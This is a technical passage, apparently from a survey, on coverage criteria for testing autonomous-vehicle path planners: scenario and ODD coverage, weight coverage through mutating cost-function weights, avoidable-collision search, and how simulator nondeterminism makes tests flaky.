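| All features | 26% |

The simulations had covered every class of road after 12,233 segments, about a tenth of the total. Of the classes in the full tree, 3,702 never occurred. Some may be impossible, because the formula for the tree's size gives only an upper limit. Others were missing because of the maps. The three maps have only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so a yield sign in heavy traffic never occurred.

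More driving of the same kind fills such gaps slowly. When segments were classified by both the road and the other road users, three quarters of them fell into 15 of the 175 classes observed. On multi-lane roads, 95% of the segments had oncoming traffic, but only 0.25% contained an overtaking manoeuvre.

These classes do record some of the ego vehicle's decisions, because overtaking is one of its own actions. For the street with the parked car, a tester could require one test in which the ego vehicle passes despite oncoming traffic and one in which it doesn't. This is better than counting gaps alone, because a suite in which the ego vehicle always passes would no longer reach 100% coverage. It still doesn't expose the missing margin, because the tests at 30 and 55 metres meet both requirements.

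### Covering the operational design domain

The operational design domain of a driving system is the set of roads, weather and traffic conditions in which it has to work. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset contains all the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in this domain. Since nobody can list every situation, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) asks for tests that cover all the essential ones. Someone has to decide which these are. (Related measures count the situations in which a vehicle finds itself, or the requirements it has to meet, as *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) explains.)

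Many test scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, so gaps in the recordings can become gaps in the tests. Four metrics for finding them appear in the work of de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*. They sort scenarios into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and attach tags, such as "vehicle in the left lane". If N is the number of scenarios in a category that carry a certain tag, the tag-based coverage is

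coverage(n) = sum of min(n, N) over all pairs of tag and category / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The database should contain n examples of each pair. Because of the minimum, extra examples of one pair can't make up for a missing example of another.

De Gelder and colleagues applied this to HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 100,000 vehicles. They used 10 categories and 18 tags, which makes 180 pairs. Every pair occurred at least ten times, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, nine pairs fall short, and the published counts give a coverage of 96.6%. One of these pairs, in which the ego vehicle merges into an occupied lane with another vehicle beside it on the left, occurs in only 17 scenarios.

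The other three metrics check whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings:

- **Time-based coverage** is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- **Actor-based coverage** is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. The tester defines who is relevant, for instance everyone who comes within 50 metres.
- **Actor-over-time-based coverage** is the share of the time a road user is relevant during which he or she is also part of a scenario, averaged over all road users. It reveals cases where a scenario includes a vehicle only while it is far away.

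In HighD, time-based coverage was about 75%. In the other quarter of moments, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten categories, or no other vehicle was present. De Gelder and colleagues note that an eleventh category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise coverage to 100%. Adding this category would be reasonable, but it would add no data. They also warn that two very broad categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would achieve 100% coverage while missing important details.

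The tags in a scenario database describe positions, relative speeds and manoeuvres in broad terms. A database can therefore contain a hundred examples of every pair of tags and still have none in which a vehicle cuts in at the distance where a particular planner switches from easing off to braking hard.

### Graphs and neighbourhoods

Two recent methods try to avoid fixed buckets or make better use of them. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent a traffic scene as a graph in which each road user is a node and links show who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. The method works for any number of vehicles, whereas a table of buckets needs a fixed set of columns.

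They drew 18 typical patterns by hand, such as a vehicle leaving the lane ahead at an intersection, and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes simulated in CARLA. The patterns achieved 62% node coverage over both datasets. A vehicle left the lane ahead at an intersection in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulations, at 42.3% against 31.8%.

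In the street with the parked car, these patterns have the same weakness as the scenario classes. The program can link the ego vehicle to oncoming vehicles up to 100 metres ahead, so gaps of 45 and 55 metres can produce the same pattern.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. The network receives the distances. During training, however, the program slightly altered the speeds and distances in two copies of a scene and removed some links, and the network learned to give both copies similar lists. This makes sense for finding near-duplicates, but scenes with gaps of 49 and 51 metres will probably also get similar lists, although the planner waits in one and passes in the other.

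*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* (2025) keeps the grid but counts each test as covering a box of surrounding points. The box is small where the situation is dangerous and common, and larger elsewhere. In one example, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle. Sixteen relative speeds, 46 distances and 16 durations give 11,776 grid points, which 482 tests cover. A simpler example with a braking vehicle has two parameters and 1,491 points, which 141 tests cover.

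The researchers compared their method with three others on the cut-in example, allowing each method 482 tests. They also measured how accurately the tests located the boundary between collision and no collision.

| Method | Grid points covered | Error in locating the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage method | 100% | 8% |
| Combinatorial testing | 86.5% | 14% |
| Random (Monte Carlo) sampling | 84.3% | 19% |
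| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 7% |

Importance sampling, which concentrates tests where danger and probability are both high, had the lowest coverage but located the boundary most accurately, so achieving high coverage and locating the boundary are evidently different goals.

The size of the boxes comes from traffic statistics and a model of a human driver, regardless of the planner under test, so a testing organisation can use the same scenarios for every manufacturer. But the method assumes that the planner performs evenly across the whole range, and a box can extend across a point where a particular planner changes its decision. The boundary in the experiment is not a boundary between decisions either, since a planner can switch from waiting to passing without a collision on either side.

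### The case for scenario coverage

A test suite without oncoming cars can't show how the planner deals with them, however thorough it is in other respects. Scenario coverage finds such omissions and tells the tester which scenario to add. It can also be computed for any planner, including a neural network, because it requires no access to code or weights. (Criteria based on the vehicle's physical surroundings or on formal driving rules share this advantage.)

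Safety frameworks also call for test scenarios that cover the operational design domain. Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any component failing, requires test scenarios to represent the domain. The standard doesn't specify how to choose them. The University of York's safety guidance, *Defining operating scenarios*, tells developers to define scenarios that cover the domain and then check that they do. De Gelder and colleagues cite the same requirement in an assessment framework proposed at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle regulations. Weissensteiner, Stettinger and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Design Domain-Driven Coverage for the Safety Argumentation of Automated Vehicles*, use coverage of the domain to support safety arguments.

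In June 2026 UNECE adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate safety in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads (UN News, 2026). They will need a way to show that the situations they chose to test were varied enough.

The only objection to scenario coverage is that it isn't sufficient. Birkemeyer and colleagues, for example, keep the ranges and their pairwise combinations, and improve the tests by varying the values within them. In the street with the parked car, a random gap between 40 and 60 metres has an even chance of falling below 50, where the planner without the margin wrongly passes. Five random tests in this bucket have a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, chance of including at least one such gap. But the tester doesn't know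 in advance which buckets contain a change of decision, so would have to run five tests in each. For the grid of three quantities with twelve buckets each, that is 8,640 simulations.

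## How can the weights of the cost function stand in for decisions?

A planner's decisions depend on its cost function as well as on the traffic, so scenario coverage can't show where they change. Laurent and colleagues therefore start from the cost function's weights, a short list of numbers that a tester can read and change. These weights help determine how the planner ranks its candidate paths. The resulting criterion, weight coverage, requires at least one scenario per weight in which a different value of that weight would have changed the ego vehicle's behaviour.

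Laurent and colleagues call this a minimal condition for testing a planner. If the comfort weight could take any value without affecting any drive in the test suite, the suite has not tested how the planner trades comfort against other goals.

### The planner and its six weights

The planner under test came from an industrial partner. Its candidate paths run from the front of the ego vehicle to a grid of points ahead. The designers aimed for safety, respect for the vehicle's physical limits, compliance with traffic rules, and comfort. The cost function has six weights.

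| Weight | Effect on the cost of a path |
|---|---|
| w₁ | Multiplies the largest lateral acceleration |
| w₂ | Fixed penalty if lateral acceleration exceeds a threshold |
| w₃ | Fixed penalty if speed exceeds the speed limit |
| w₄ | Fixed penalty if acceleration exceeds a threshold |
| w₅ | Fixed penalty if deceleration exceeds a threshold |
| w₆ | Fixed penalty if the path curves more sharply than a threshold |

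A weight can serve several aims. A high w₁, for example, keeps the ego vehicle from cornering hard, which is safer and more comfortable. The partner had already calibrated the six values and was satisfied with how the planner drove.

### The definition

Let PP_w(s) be the path that the planner with weights w drives in scenario s, and let M be a metric, which is anything a tester can measure about a path. Scenario s covers the weight wᵢ with respect to M if there is some other value wᵢ′ for which

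M(PP_w(s)) ≠ M(PP_w′(s))

Here w′ is the set of weights w with wᵢ′ in place of wᵢ. A test suite covers a weight if at least one of its scenarios does.

Laurent and colleagues compare this with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which sets the same requirement for each elementary condition in a program. Unlike a condition, which has only one other value, a weight has infinitely many, so the definition requires only that at least one of them change the result.

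### When does a new weight change the decision?

Changing a weight can change the decision only if the candidate paths differ in the aspect that the weight concerns. Otherwise, the change alters every candidate's cost by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. For example, if no candidate breaks the speed limit, none incurs the speeding penalty, so w₃ can have any value without affecting the decision. The same is true if every candidate breaks the limit, since they all incur the same penalty.

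Because the cost function is a weighted sum, a tester can work out exactly when the ranking changes. Hold every weight fixed except one, w. The total cost of candidate j is then

cost of j = bⱼ + w × Jⱼ

where bⱼ is the sum of all its other costs and Jⱼ measures the aspect in question. On a graph with w along the horizontal axis, each candidate is a straight line that starts at height bⱼ and rises with slope Jⱼ. The planner chooses the candidate whose line is lowest at the current value of w.

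The street with the parked car can serve as an illustration. (Its numbers are invented and have nothing to do with the partner's planner.) The weight on lateral acceleration is 0.4, and the three lines are

- path A, the sharp swerve: 2 + 3w
- path B, the gentle curve: 4 + w
- path C, waiting: 7

The lines for A and B cross at w = 1, where both paths cost 5. The lines for B and C cross at w = 3, where both cost 7. The planner therefore chooses A for any weight below 1, B for weights between 1 and 3, and C for weights above 3. As the weight on lateral acceleration rises, the planner can only switch to paths with less lateral acceleration.

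The weight is covered in this street because a value of 2 would make the planner choose the gentle curve. But a tester who didn't know the three formulas would have to find such a value by trial and error.

### Seven multipliers

No one can try every value of a weight, so Laurent and colleagues estimate coverage with mutants. They make each mutant by multiplying one weight by 0, which removes its effect, or by 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 or 10. They count a weight as covered if a scenario kills at least one of its seven mutants.

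These mutants serve only to disturb the planner enough that it may decide differently. As Laurent and colleagues point out, unlike most mutants, they do not imitate programming mistakes.

The next table applies the seven multipliers to the illustration.

| Multiplier | Weight | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 7 | A |
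| 0.9 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 4.36 | 7 | A |
| 1 (original) | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7 | A |
| 1.1 | 0.44 | 3.32 | 4.44 | 7 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 7 | A |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 8 | 7 | C |

Only the tenfold mutant changes the decision, from the sharp swerve to waiting. No mutant produces the gentle curve, which would take a multiplier between 2.5 and 7.5. The estimate correctly counts the weight as covered, but it doesn't show how many different decisions the weight can produce.

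Laurent and colleagues argue that the seven multipliers are unlikely to miss a covered weight, because the planner's cost function is linear. If no mutant changes the result, only a value more extreme than the mutants could do so, and they doubt that a scenario meaningfully covers a weight if only a massive change has any effect.

The straight lines support this reply. Two of them can cross only once, so a candidate that has the lowest cost at two values of a weight also has the lowest cost at every value in between. The argument extends to a whole drive, provided that the simulation is repeatable and ties don't interfere. The original planner and a mutant start in the same state, and they can separate only in a cycle where they choose differently from the same candidates. If the path stays the same with the multipliers 0 and 10, it therefore stays the same with every multiplier between them.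 Those two would be enough to find out whether the path changes at all. The five milder ones show how far the weight must move before the planner chooses differently. If a mutant is killed at 1.1, for example, there is a crossing point within 10% of the original weight.

### Three ways to compare two drives

Laurent and colleagues define three mutation oracles, each with a threshold θ that an expert must choose. In the formulas, p is the original planner's path and p′ is the mutant's path in the same scenario.

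The **position oracle**, which they call the path oracle, compares where the ego vehicle is at each moment t. The mutant is killed if, at any moment,

distance(p(t), p′(t)) > θ_P

The **safety oracle** compares how close the ego vehicle came to anything else. If minDis(p) is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other object during the drive, the condition is

|minDis(p) − minDis(p′)| > θ_S

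The **comfort oracle** uses comf(p), the largest acceleration or deceleration during the drive:

|comf(p) − comf(p′)| > θ_C

The safety and comfort formulas take the absolute value of the difference, so a mutant can be killed for driving better than the original as well as for driving worse. A killed mutant therefore shows that the weight mattered, but not that the planner did anything wrong.

The position oracle is the easiest to satisfy. If a mutant moves off half a second later but drives the same route, the ego vehicle is in a different place at the same moment, yet its closest approach to a parked car may be unchanged. With all thresholds at zero, the position oracle also kills every mutant that the safety oracle kills.

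The argument about 0 and 10 doesn't hold for the safety and comfort oracles. Suppose that path A clears the parked car by one metre, path B clears it by two, and path C stops one metre behind it. For simplicity, treat each path as the whole drive. The original planner chooses A. The tenfold mutant chooses C, which has the same smallest distance as A, so it survives the safety oracle. A mutant with a multiplier of 5 would choose B and be killed. The weight is therefore covered under the definition, but running the seven mutants would give the opposite result.

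### Ten scenarios and 42 mutants

Six weights and seven multipliers give 42 mutants. Laurent and colleagues ran ten scenarios on the original planner and on each mutant, for a total of 430 simulations. They designed nine of the scenarios by hand to include a range of manoeuvres, and found the tenth with a search for dangerous situations. To make the oracles easier to compare, they set every threshold to zero, so any difference killed a mutant.

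The table shows how many of the six weights each scenario covered. Traffic drives on the left, so a right turn crosses the oncoming lane.

| Scenario | Position oracle | Safety oracle | Comfort oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two objects cross the street close in front of the ego vehicle | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. The ego vehicle follows a slowing vehicle while a faster one approaches from behind | 3 | 1 | 1 |
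| 3. It drives straight on, with oncoming traffic in another lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. It overtakes a parked car | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. It overtakes a parked car before an oncoming car arrives | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. It lets the oncoming car pass, then overtakes | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7. It turns right after letting an oncoming vehicle pass | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8. It turns right and gives way to a vehicle from the right | 4 | 1 | 0 |
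| 9. It turns right and meets a vehicle on the wrong side of the road | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10. It catches up with a slowing vehicle | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **All ten together** | **6** | **4** | **4** |

The suite covered all six weights under the position oracle. It covered only four under each of the other two oracles, missing the speeding penalty w₃ and the curvature penalty w₆.

Busier scenarios tended to cover more weights. The scenario with only a parked car covered two, and adding an oncoming car raised this to four. Scenarios 5, 7 and 10 covered the same weights under the safety oracle as under the position oracle. Laurent and colleagues explain that the ego vehicle gets close to other objects in these scenarios, so almost any change of path changes its smallest distance to them. In scenario 7, some mutants accelerated harder to cross before the oncoming vehicle and others accelerated less to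 let it go first, which is why the comfort oracle killed so many of them.

Plain driving in scenario 3 covered none of the weights. Going straight at a steady, legal speed incurs none of the six costs, so raising a weight can't make that path less attractive. Laurent and colleagues recommend removing scenarios like this one because they don't challenge the planner. That makes sense if the aim is to test trade-offs. But a planner with a gross fault, such as braking for every oncoming car in another lane, would fail this scenario, and a single simulation would reveal the fault.

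The multipliers reveal more about each weight than its place on the list of covered weights does. Under the position oracle, the results were:

| Weight | Scenarios that cover it | Multipliers that kill a mutant |
|---|---|---|
| w₁, lateral acceleration | 7 | 0, 0.5, 10 |
| w₂, penalty for lateral acceleration | 8 | 0, 1.5, 2, 10 |
| w₃, penalty for speeding | 1 | 0 |
| w₄, penalty for acceleration | 8 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.5, 2, 10 |
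| w₅, penalty for deceleration | 6 | 0, 0.5, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 10 |
| w₆, penalty for curvature | 1 | 10 |

Whenever the tests killed a mutant with a mild change to a weight, they also killed the mutants with stronger changes in the same direction, as the straight lines predict. Only w₄ and w₅ had mutants killed at a change of 10%. The two weights that the other oracles missed, w₃ and w₆, had mutants killed only at the most extreme multipliers, so by the standard that Laurent and colleagues suggest, they are the least convincingly covered.

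Weight coverage is also far more lenient than an ordinary mutation score, because a weight counts as covered once the suite kills one of its mutants. The suite killed 21 of the 42 mutants (50%) under the position oracle, 16 (38%) under the safety oracle and 7 (17%) under the comfort oracle. Weight coverage was 100%, 67% and 67%, respectively.

### An explanation that doesn't fit the table

The paper gives a plausible explanation for the result with w₃, the weight on the speeding penalty. In scenario 1, two objects cross close in front of the ego vehicle. Without the penalty, the vehicle drives faster and escapes the danger sooner, but its smallest distance to the objects stays the same, so only the position oracle detects a difference.

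The account of w₆, the weight that penalizes sudden changes of direction, is similar. In scenario 2, the ego vehicle is between a slowing car in front and a fast one behind. Laurent and colleagues write that relaxing the penalty lets the planner find a different and safer path, but in their results, the mutants with a relaxed penalty behaved exactly like the original. Only the mutant with ten times the penalty drove differently.

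For a fixed penalty, J is 1 if a path crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so as the weight increases, each candidate's cost either rises by as much as the weight or stays the same. If the planner has chosen a path without the penalty, raising the penalty can't change its choice. The tenfold mutant of w₆ can therefore have diverged from the original only in a cycle where the original chose a path that curved more sharply than the threshold and the larger penalty made the mutant choose one that didn't. If the table is right, the mutant steered less sharply than the original, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation. The results also don't support the word "safer", because the smallest distance to other objects did not change.

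The weight is covered either way, but the episode shows that a tester who wants to know why a weight matters in a scenario should look at which multipliers killed its mutants, and then at the paths.

Mutants used in this way help with debugging. According to Laurent and Arcaini, changing a system's parameters helps explain why the system made a decision during a test. If the ego vehicle waits behind the parked car whatever the weight on lateral acceleration, comfort in bends was not the reason. Arcaini, Calò and colleagues (2021) use parameter changes for both testing and debugging in *Parameter-Based Testing and Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Several of them had already worked on weight coverage or on the avoidable collisions described below.

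### Searching for scenarios that cover a weight

A tester who finds an uncovered weight needs a new scenario to cover it, which is hard to guess. *Achieving Weight Coverage for an Autonomous Driving System with Search-based Test Generation* (2020) uses a search algorithm to look for one. Like a fuzzer, the algorithm keeps varying the scenarios that score best.

Tang and colleagues describe two versions of the method in their survey. The single-weight approach searches for scenarios that cover one particular weight, while the multi-weight approach uses a multi-objective search to find scenarios that cover several. Covering four weights with one scenario saves simulations, but those weights may affect different decisions. For example, one may matter when the ego vehicle pulls out and another when it brakes three seconds later.

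The choice of score largely determines how well such a search works. *Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, describes objective functions that specify which behaviour to cover, such as a decision where the planner avoids too much curvature. A score that recorded only whether the behaviour was covered would work poorly, because most scenarios would get the same result and the search would have no basis for choosing which ones to improve. The distance between the two paths has the same weakness, since it stays at zero until the mutant makes a different choice.

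The costs of the candidates change more gradually. In the illustration, the mutant with the doubled weight still chooses path A, but A's lead over B has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.4. If a slightly wider parked car reduced the lead to 0.2, a search that used the lead as its score would keep that change and try widening the car further.

### Collisions that other weights would have prevented

Changing the weights can also help testers decide which crashes to attribute to the planner. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) calls a collision avoidable if the same planner with different weights would not have collided in the same scenario. A tester can check this by simulation, without asking an expert to analyse the crash.

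The idea is closely related to weight coverage. If the metric M is "collision or no collision" and changing a single weight prevents the crash, the scenario covers that weight with respect to M. However, Calò and colleagues may change several weights at once, and they are looking for faults rather than measuring a test suite. Tang and colleagues note in their survey that avoidable collisions matter more than unavoidable ones because engineers have to rework the system to eliminate them.

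The experiments compare two ways of finding such collisions. The sequential approach, which follows industrial practice, first searches for a collision and then for weights that would have prevented it. The combined approach searches for both at once. It found more avoidable collisions, and found some even where the sequential approach found none, because a search for collisions alone may lead to crashes so severe that no setting of the weights prevents them. For example, a scenario in which an oncoming driver swerves into the ego vehicle at the last moment scores highly for danger but is useless for improving the planner.

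A poster by Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, explains how the combined search works. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of possible solutions and recombines the best ones. Each solution consists of a scenario and an alternative set of weights, and the algorithm pursues two objectives:

- to make the drive with the original weights as much more dangerous as possible than the drive with the alternative weights
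- to keep the alternative weights as close as possible to the original ones

Without the second objective, the search could produce weights that make the planner so cautious that the ego vehicle hardly moves. The vehicle would avoid many collisions, but passengers would not want to ride in it.

Weights that prevent one collision may not prevent others. The group therefore extended the search to several scenarios, looking for a single alternative set of weights that prevents more than one collision. They also concluded that no configuration is best everywhere, and built a version of the planner that adjusts its weights while driving, based on its observed surroundings. Because the weights in that version are not fixed, a tester would have to decide what to mutate before applying weight coverage.

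An avoidable collision shows that the planner could have done better, but not what is wrong with it. Suppose again that a programmer has forgotten the term for oncoming cars, and the ego vehicle swerves around the parked car and hits an oncoming one. With ten times the weight on lateral acceleration, the planner would wait, so the collision counts as avoidable. But the new weight would also make it wait behind parked cars on empty streets, and the term for oncoming cars would still be missing. A collision can also wrongly count as unavoidable. If the planner never generates a path through the only gap, no weights will help, although a different planner might have got through. The search may also miss weights that would have prevented the collision.

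Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) also separate avoidable from unavoidable accidents to find defects specific to a planner, but they do so without changing the weights. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, they search for collisions at intersections in simulations where the other road users behave in varied ways.

The rule in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collisions, relies on the space around the ego vehicle. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of room to the side, or more room ahead than the stopping distance

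d = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where v is the speed in metres per second and 6.5 is the deceleration in metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, d is 100/13 + 1.5, or about 9.2 metres. In one of the two experimental setups, the rule labelled 39.8% of the collisions of CARLA's built-in autopilot avoidable, and 84.1% of those of a learned controller.

This rule works for systems without readable weights. But it depends on the chosen limits of 5 metres and 6.5 metres per second squared, and free space to the side doesn't guarantee that the vehicle could have reached it in time. Calò and colleagues need no such limits, because they label a collision avoidable only when the ego vehicle avoids it in a simulation.

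How to tell avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones remains an open question. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) criticise existing studies for lacking a principled way to do so, and propose benchmarks that formally define when a collision is avoidable.

### How much is left untested when every weight is covered?

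Six weights are very few items to cover for a planner that makes thousands of decisions. In the published results, scenarios 1, 2 and 10 together cover all six under the position oracle, so a suite of just these three would score 100%, although it contains no parked car, no turn at a junction and no oncoming traffic. Under the safety oracle, scenario 5 alone covers the same four weights as the whole suite. Once a weight is covered, another test for it does not raise the score, even if the new scenario would lead to a completely different decision.

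A tester could make the criterion stricter by requiring the suite to kill the mild mutants as well. A change of 10% alters the decision only if two candidates have nearly the same cost, so such tests lie close to a point where the planner changes its decision. Those are the tests that the gap buckets missed. The planner without the safety margin passes at any gap above 40 metres, so a test at 41 metres would show the ego vehicle returning to its lane with the oncoming car one metre away. (A test at 39 metres would be just as close to the change but would show nothing unusual, so even the stricter rule is no guarantee.)

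The 2019 definition also changes only one weight at a time and holds the others fixed, although the survey by Tang and colleagues describes weight coverage as a way to generate scenarios that cover more diverse combinations of weights. The criterion can therefore miss weights that together determine a decision. Suppose that passing the parked car costs 3, plus a penalty of 10 for speeding and a penalty of 10 for a sharp curve, and that waiting costs 7. Passing costs 23 in total, so the planner waits. If a mutant removes just one penalty, passing still costs 13 and the planner still waits. Raising a penalty only makes passing cost more. The scenario therefore covers neither weight, even though the planner would pass if both penalties were removed, because passing would then cost only 3.

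MC/DC has the same property. A test in which the vehicle is both too fast and too close doesn't show the effect of either condition in `speed > limit or gap < 1`, because each is sufficient by itself. Testers therefore add tests in which only one condition is true, and they can do the same with weights. But weight coverage doesn't require a test in which two weights matter together. Mutating the weights in every combination would take about 2.6 million simulations instead of 430. Each of the six weights could keep its original value or be changed by one of seven multipliers, which gives 8⁶ = 262,144 versions of the planner, each run on ten scenarios.

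If no scenario covers a weight, either the suite lacks the right scenario or the weight never affects a decision and so cannot be covered. The second case is worth reporting, because the designers presumably included the weight for a reason. Laurent and colleagues concede that no general procedure can tell the two cases apart. Equivalent mutants pose a similar problem, but here testers have only six weights to consider.

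Faults that involve no weight are a more serious gap. A forgotten term has no weight to mutate, so full coverage can't reveal that it is missing. The industrial planner's six weights concern acceleration, speed and curvature, not the distance to other objects. The planner also aims to keep safe distances, so some other part of it must handle them, and a suite can cover all six weights without showing that this part ever affected a decision. Faults can also lie in thresholds, which are not weights. Apollo's refusal to change lanes, for example, came from a margin that was eight centimetres too small. Laurent and some of the same colleagues later included thresholds in parameter coverage, which also allows for simulations that vary between runs.

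Another objection is that the criterion depends on one kind of planner. Two planners that drive identically can have different numbers of weights, and so different coverage from the same tests. A planner without a readable cost function has no weights to cover, so its tester has to group paths by some other rule. Tang and colleagues write in their survey that most planner metrics are specific to particular systems, and that whether they work for others remains to be explored. Laurent and colleagues answer that a solution to a specific problem sometimes has to be specific, and that striving for generality can be counterproductive. They also expect the method to work for any program that optimises a weighted function.

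Laurent and colleagues do not claim that suites with higher weight coverage find more faults. Their experiment was preliminary, with one suite of ten scenarios, and they left the connection with fault detection to future work.

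## What if the same test gives a different path each time?

Weight coverage compares one drive of the original planner with one drive of a mutant and attributes any difference to the changed weight. This works only if a scenario always produces the same drive, but in many simulators it doesn't. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran one scenario 20 times with the same version of Apollo. A stationary vehicle blocked the ego vehicle's way, and another vehicle was waiting at a red light. In 16 runs, the ego vehicle drove around the obstacle and stopped well behind the waiting vehicle. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for traffic going straight on, and hit the waiting vehicle.

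### Why the drives diverge

Apollo's planner is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same path for the same input. Huai and colleagues confirmed this with the developers of Apollo and Autoware. But the input varies between runs of the same test. The modules of a driving system run in parallel, each at its own pace, and exchange messages over a shared channel called the message bus. In each planning cycle, the planner uses the latest messages it has received about the ego vehicle's position, the traffic lights and the predicted movements of other road users. Delivery times depend on how busy the computer is, so a message that arrives in time in one run may arrive too late in the next.

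A short delay can change a decision. In the street with the parked car, the planner passes if the gap to the oncoming car is more than 50 metres. Suppose the gap is 49.5 metres and the car is approaching at 10 metres per second. The planner waits if it has an up-to-date message about the car's position. If the message is a tenth of a second old, the gap appears to be 50.5 metres and the ego vehicle pulls out. From then on, the two drives have different inputs in every cycle.

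Paths can also vary for reasons other than message timing. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2026) reports that 30 identical simulations gave different results even without artificial sensor noise. The modules ran asynchronously, and the program that solved the motion controller's equations was non-deterministic. Simulators also add variation. Many rely on game engines. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) examines these engines by repeating tests at a simulated T-junction and comparing the paths of the vehicles and pedestrians.

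The amount of variation depends heavily on the set-up. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a learned driving system ten times on each of 220 short routes in CARLA. On 96 routes (43.6%), the number of violations, such as collisions or driving too slowly, changed from run to run. The simulator and the driving system alternated in fixed steps, so message timing probably did not cause the variation. On 217 of the 220 routes, the runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario.

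The same researchers tested another learned driver in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results. The drivers and scenarios were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the simulators, but it shows that nearly repeatable simulation is possible.

### How chance can kill a mutant

Software engineers call a test flaky if its result can change even though the program hasn't. *FlakiMe* (2019) describes how flaky tests affect mutation analysis in ordinary software. A test that passes on the original program may fail on a mutant by chance, and the mutant then counts as killed.

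Suppose that a planner collides in 20% of its runs through some scenario, and that a tester changes a weight that has no effect there. The tester runs the original and the mutant once each and compares whether they collided. The results differ if exactly one of the two collides, which has a probability of

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

So the irrelevant weight has a 32% chance of looking relevant. If we compare seven mutants of that weight with a single run of the original, the chance that at least one differs is about 83%. Noise can also hide a real effect. If the mutant never collided, a single pair of runs would still show no difference 80% of the time.

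The thresholds of zero that Laurent and colleagues used for weight coverage would be useless on such a system, because almost any two drives differ slightly. A larger threshold would filter out small variations, but not a switch between passing and waiting. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Klikovits and Arcaini, 2021) reports large variation on Autonomoose, a driving system from the University of Waterloo. Klikovits and Arcaini simulated a junction where another car ignores a stop sign, and ran each starting position of that car 30 times. The distance between the cars could vary by several metres from run to run, and no starting position led to a collision every time.

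### From weights to all decision parameters

*Parameter coverage for testing of autonomous driving systems under uncertainty* (Laurent et al., 2023) addresses this problem and also widens what tests must cover. Driving systems decide using rules as well as cost functions, and both contain adjustable parameters, such as the threshold at which a rule applies. Parameter coverage requires tests to cover all of these parameters. A scenario covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value changes the simulation results.

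One example of the gain is Apollo's refusal to change lanes because the lanes were eight centimetres too far apart. The limit on that distance includes a margin of 0.3 metres, which weight coverage leaves out because it is not a weight. But a mutant with a margin of 0.45 metres would change lanes, so the scenario covers the margin.

Thresholds need a more careful choice of mutants than weights do. For a weight, a tester can learn a lot from the two extreme multipliers, 0 and 10, because each candidate's cost is a straight line. A threshold inside a cost function behaves differently. Suppose that the planner adds 10 to the cost of any path whose top speed exceeds 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), and that the three paths in the street with the parked car have these top speeds:

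| Candidate path | Top speed | Cost with a limit of 14 m/s | Limit of 10 m/s | Limit of 0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp swerve | 12 m/s | 3.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| B: gentle curve | 9 m/s | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| C: wait | 8 m/s | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| **Choice** | | **A** | **B** | **A** |

The planner chooses path A both at a limit of zero, where every path incurs the penalty, and at ten times the original limit, where none does. It chooses B only if the limit is from 9 up to 12 metres per second. None of the seven multipliers used for weight coverage gives a limit in that range. A multiplier of 0.5 gives 7 metres per second, and 0.9 gives 12.6. All seven mutants would survive, even though the scenario covers the parameter. Values close to the speeds that occur in the scenario would work better than fixed multipliers.

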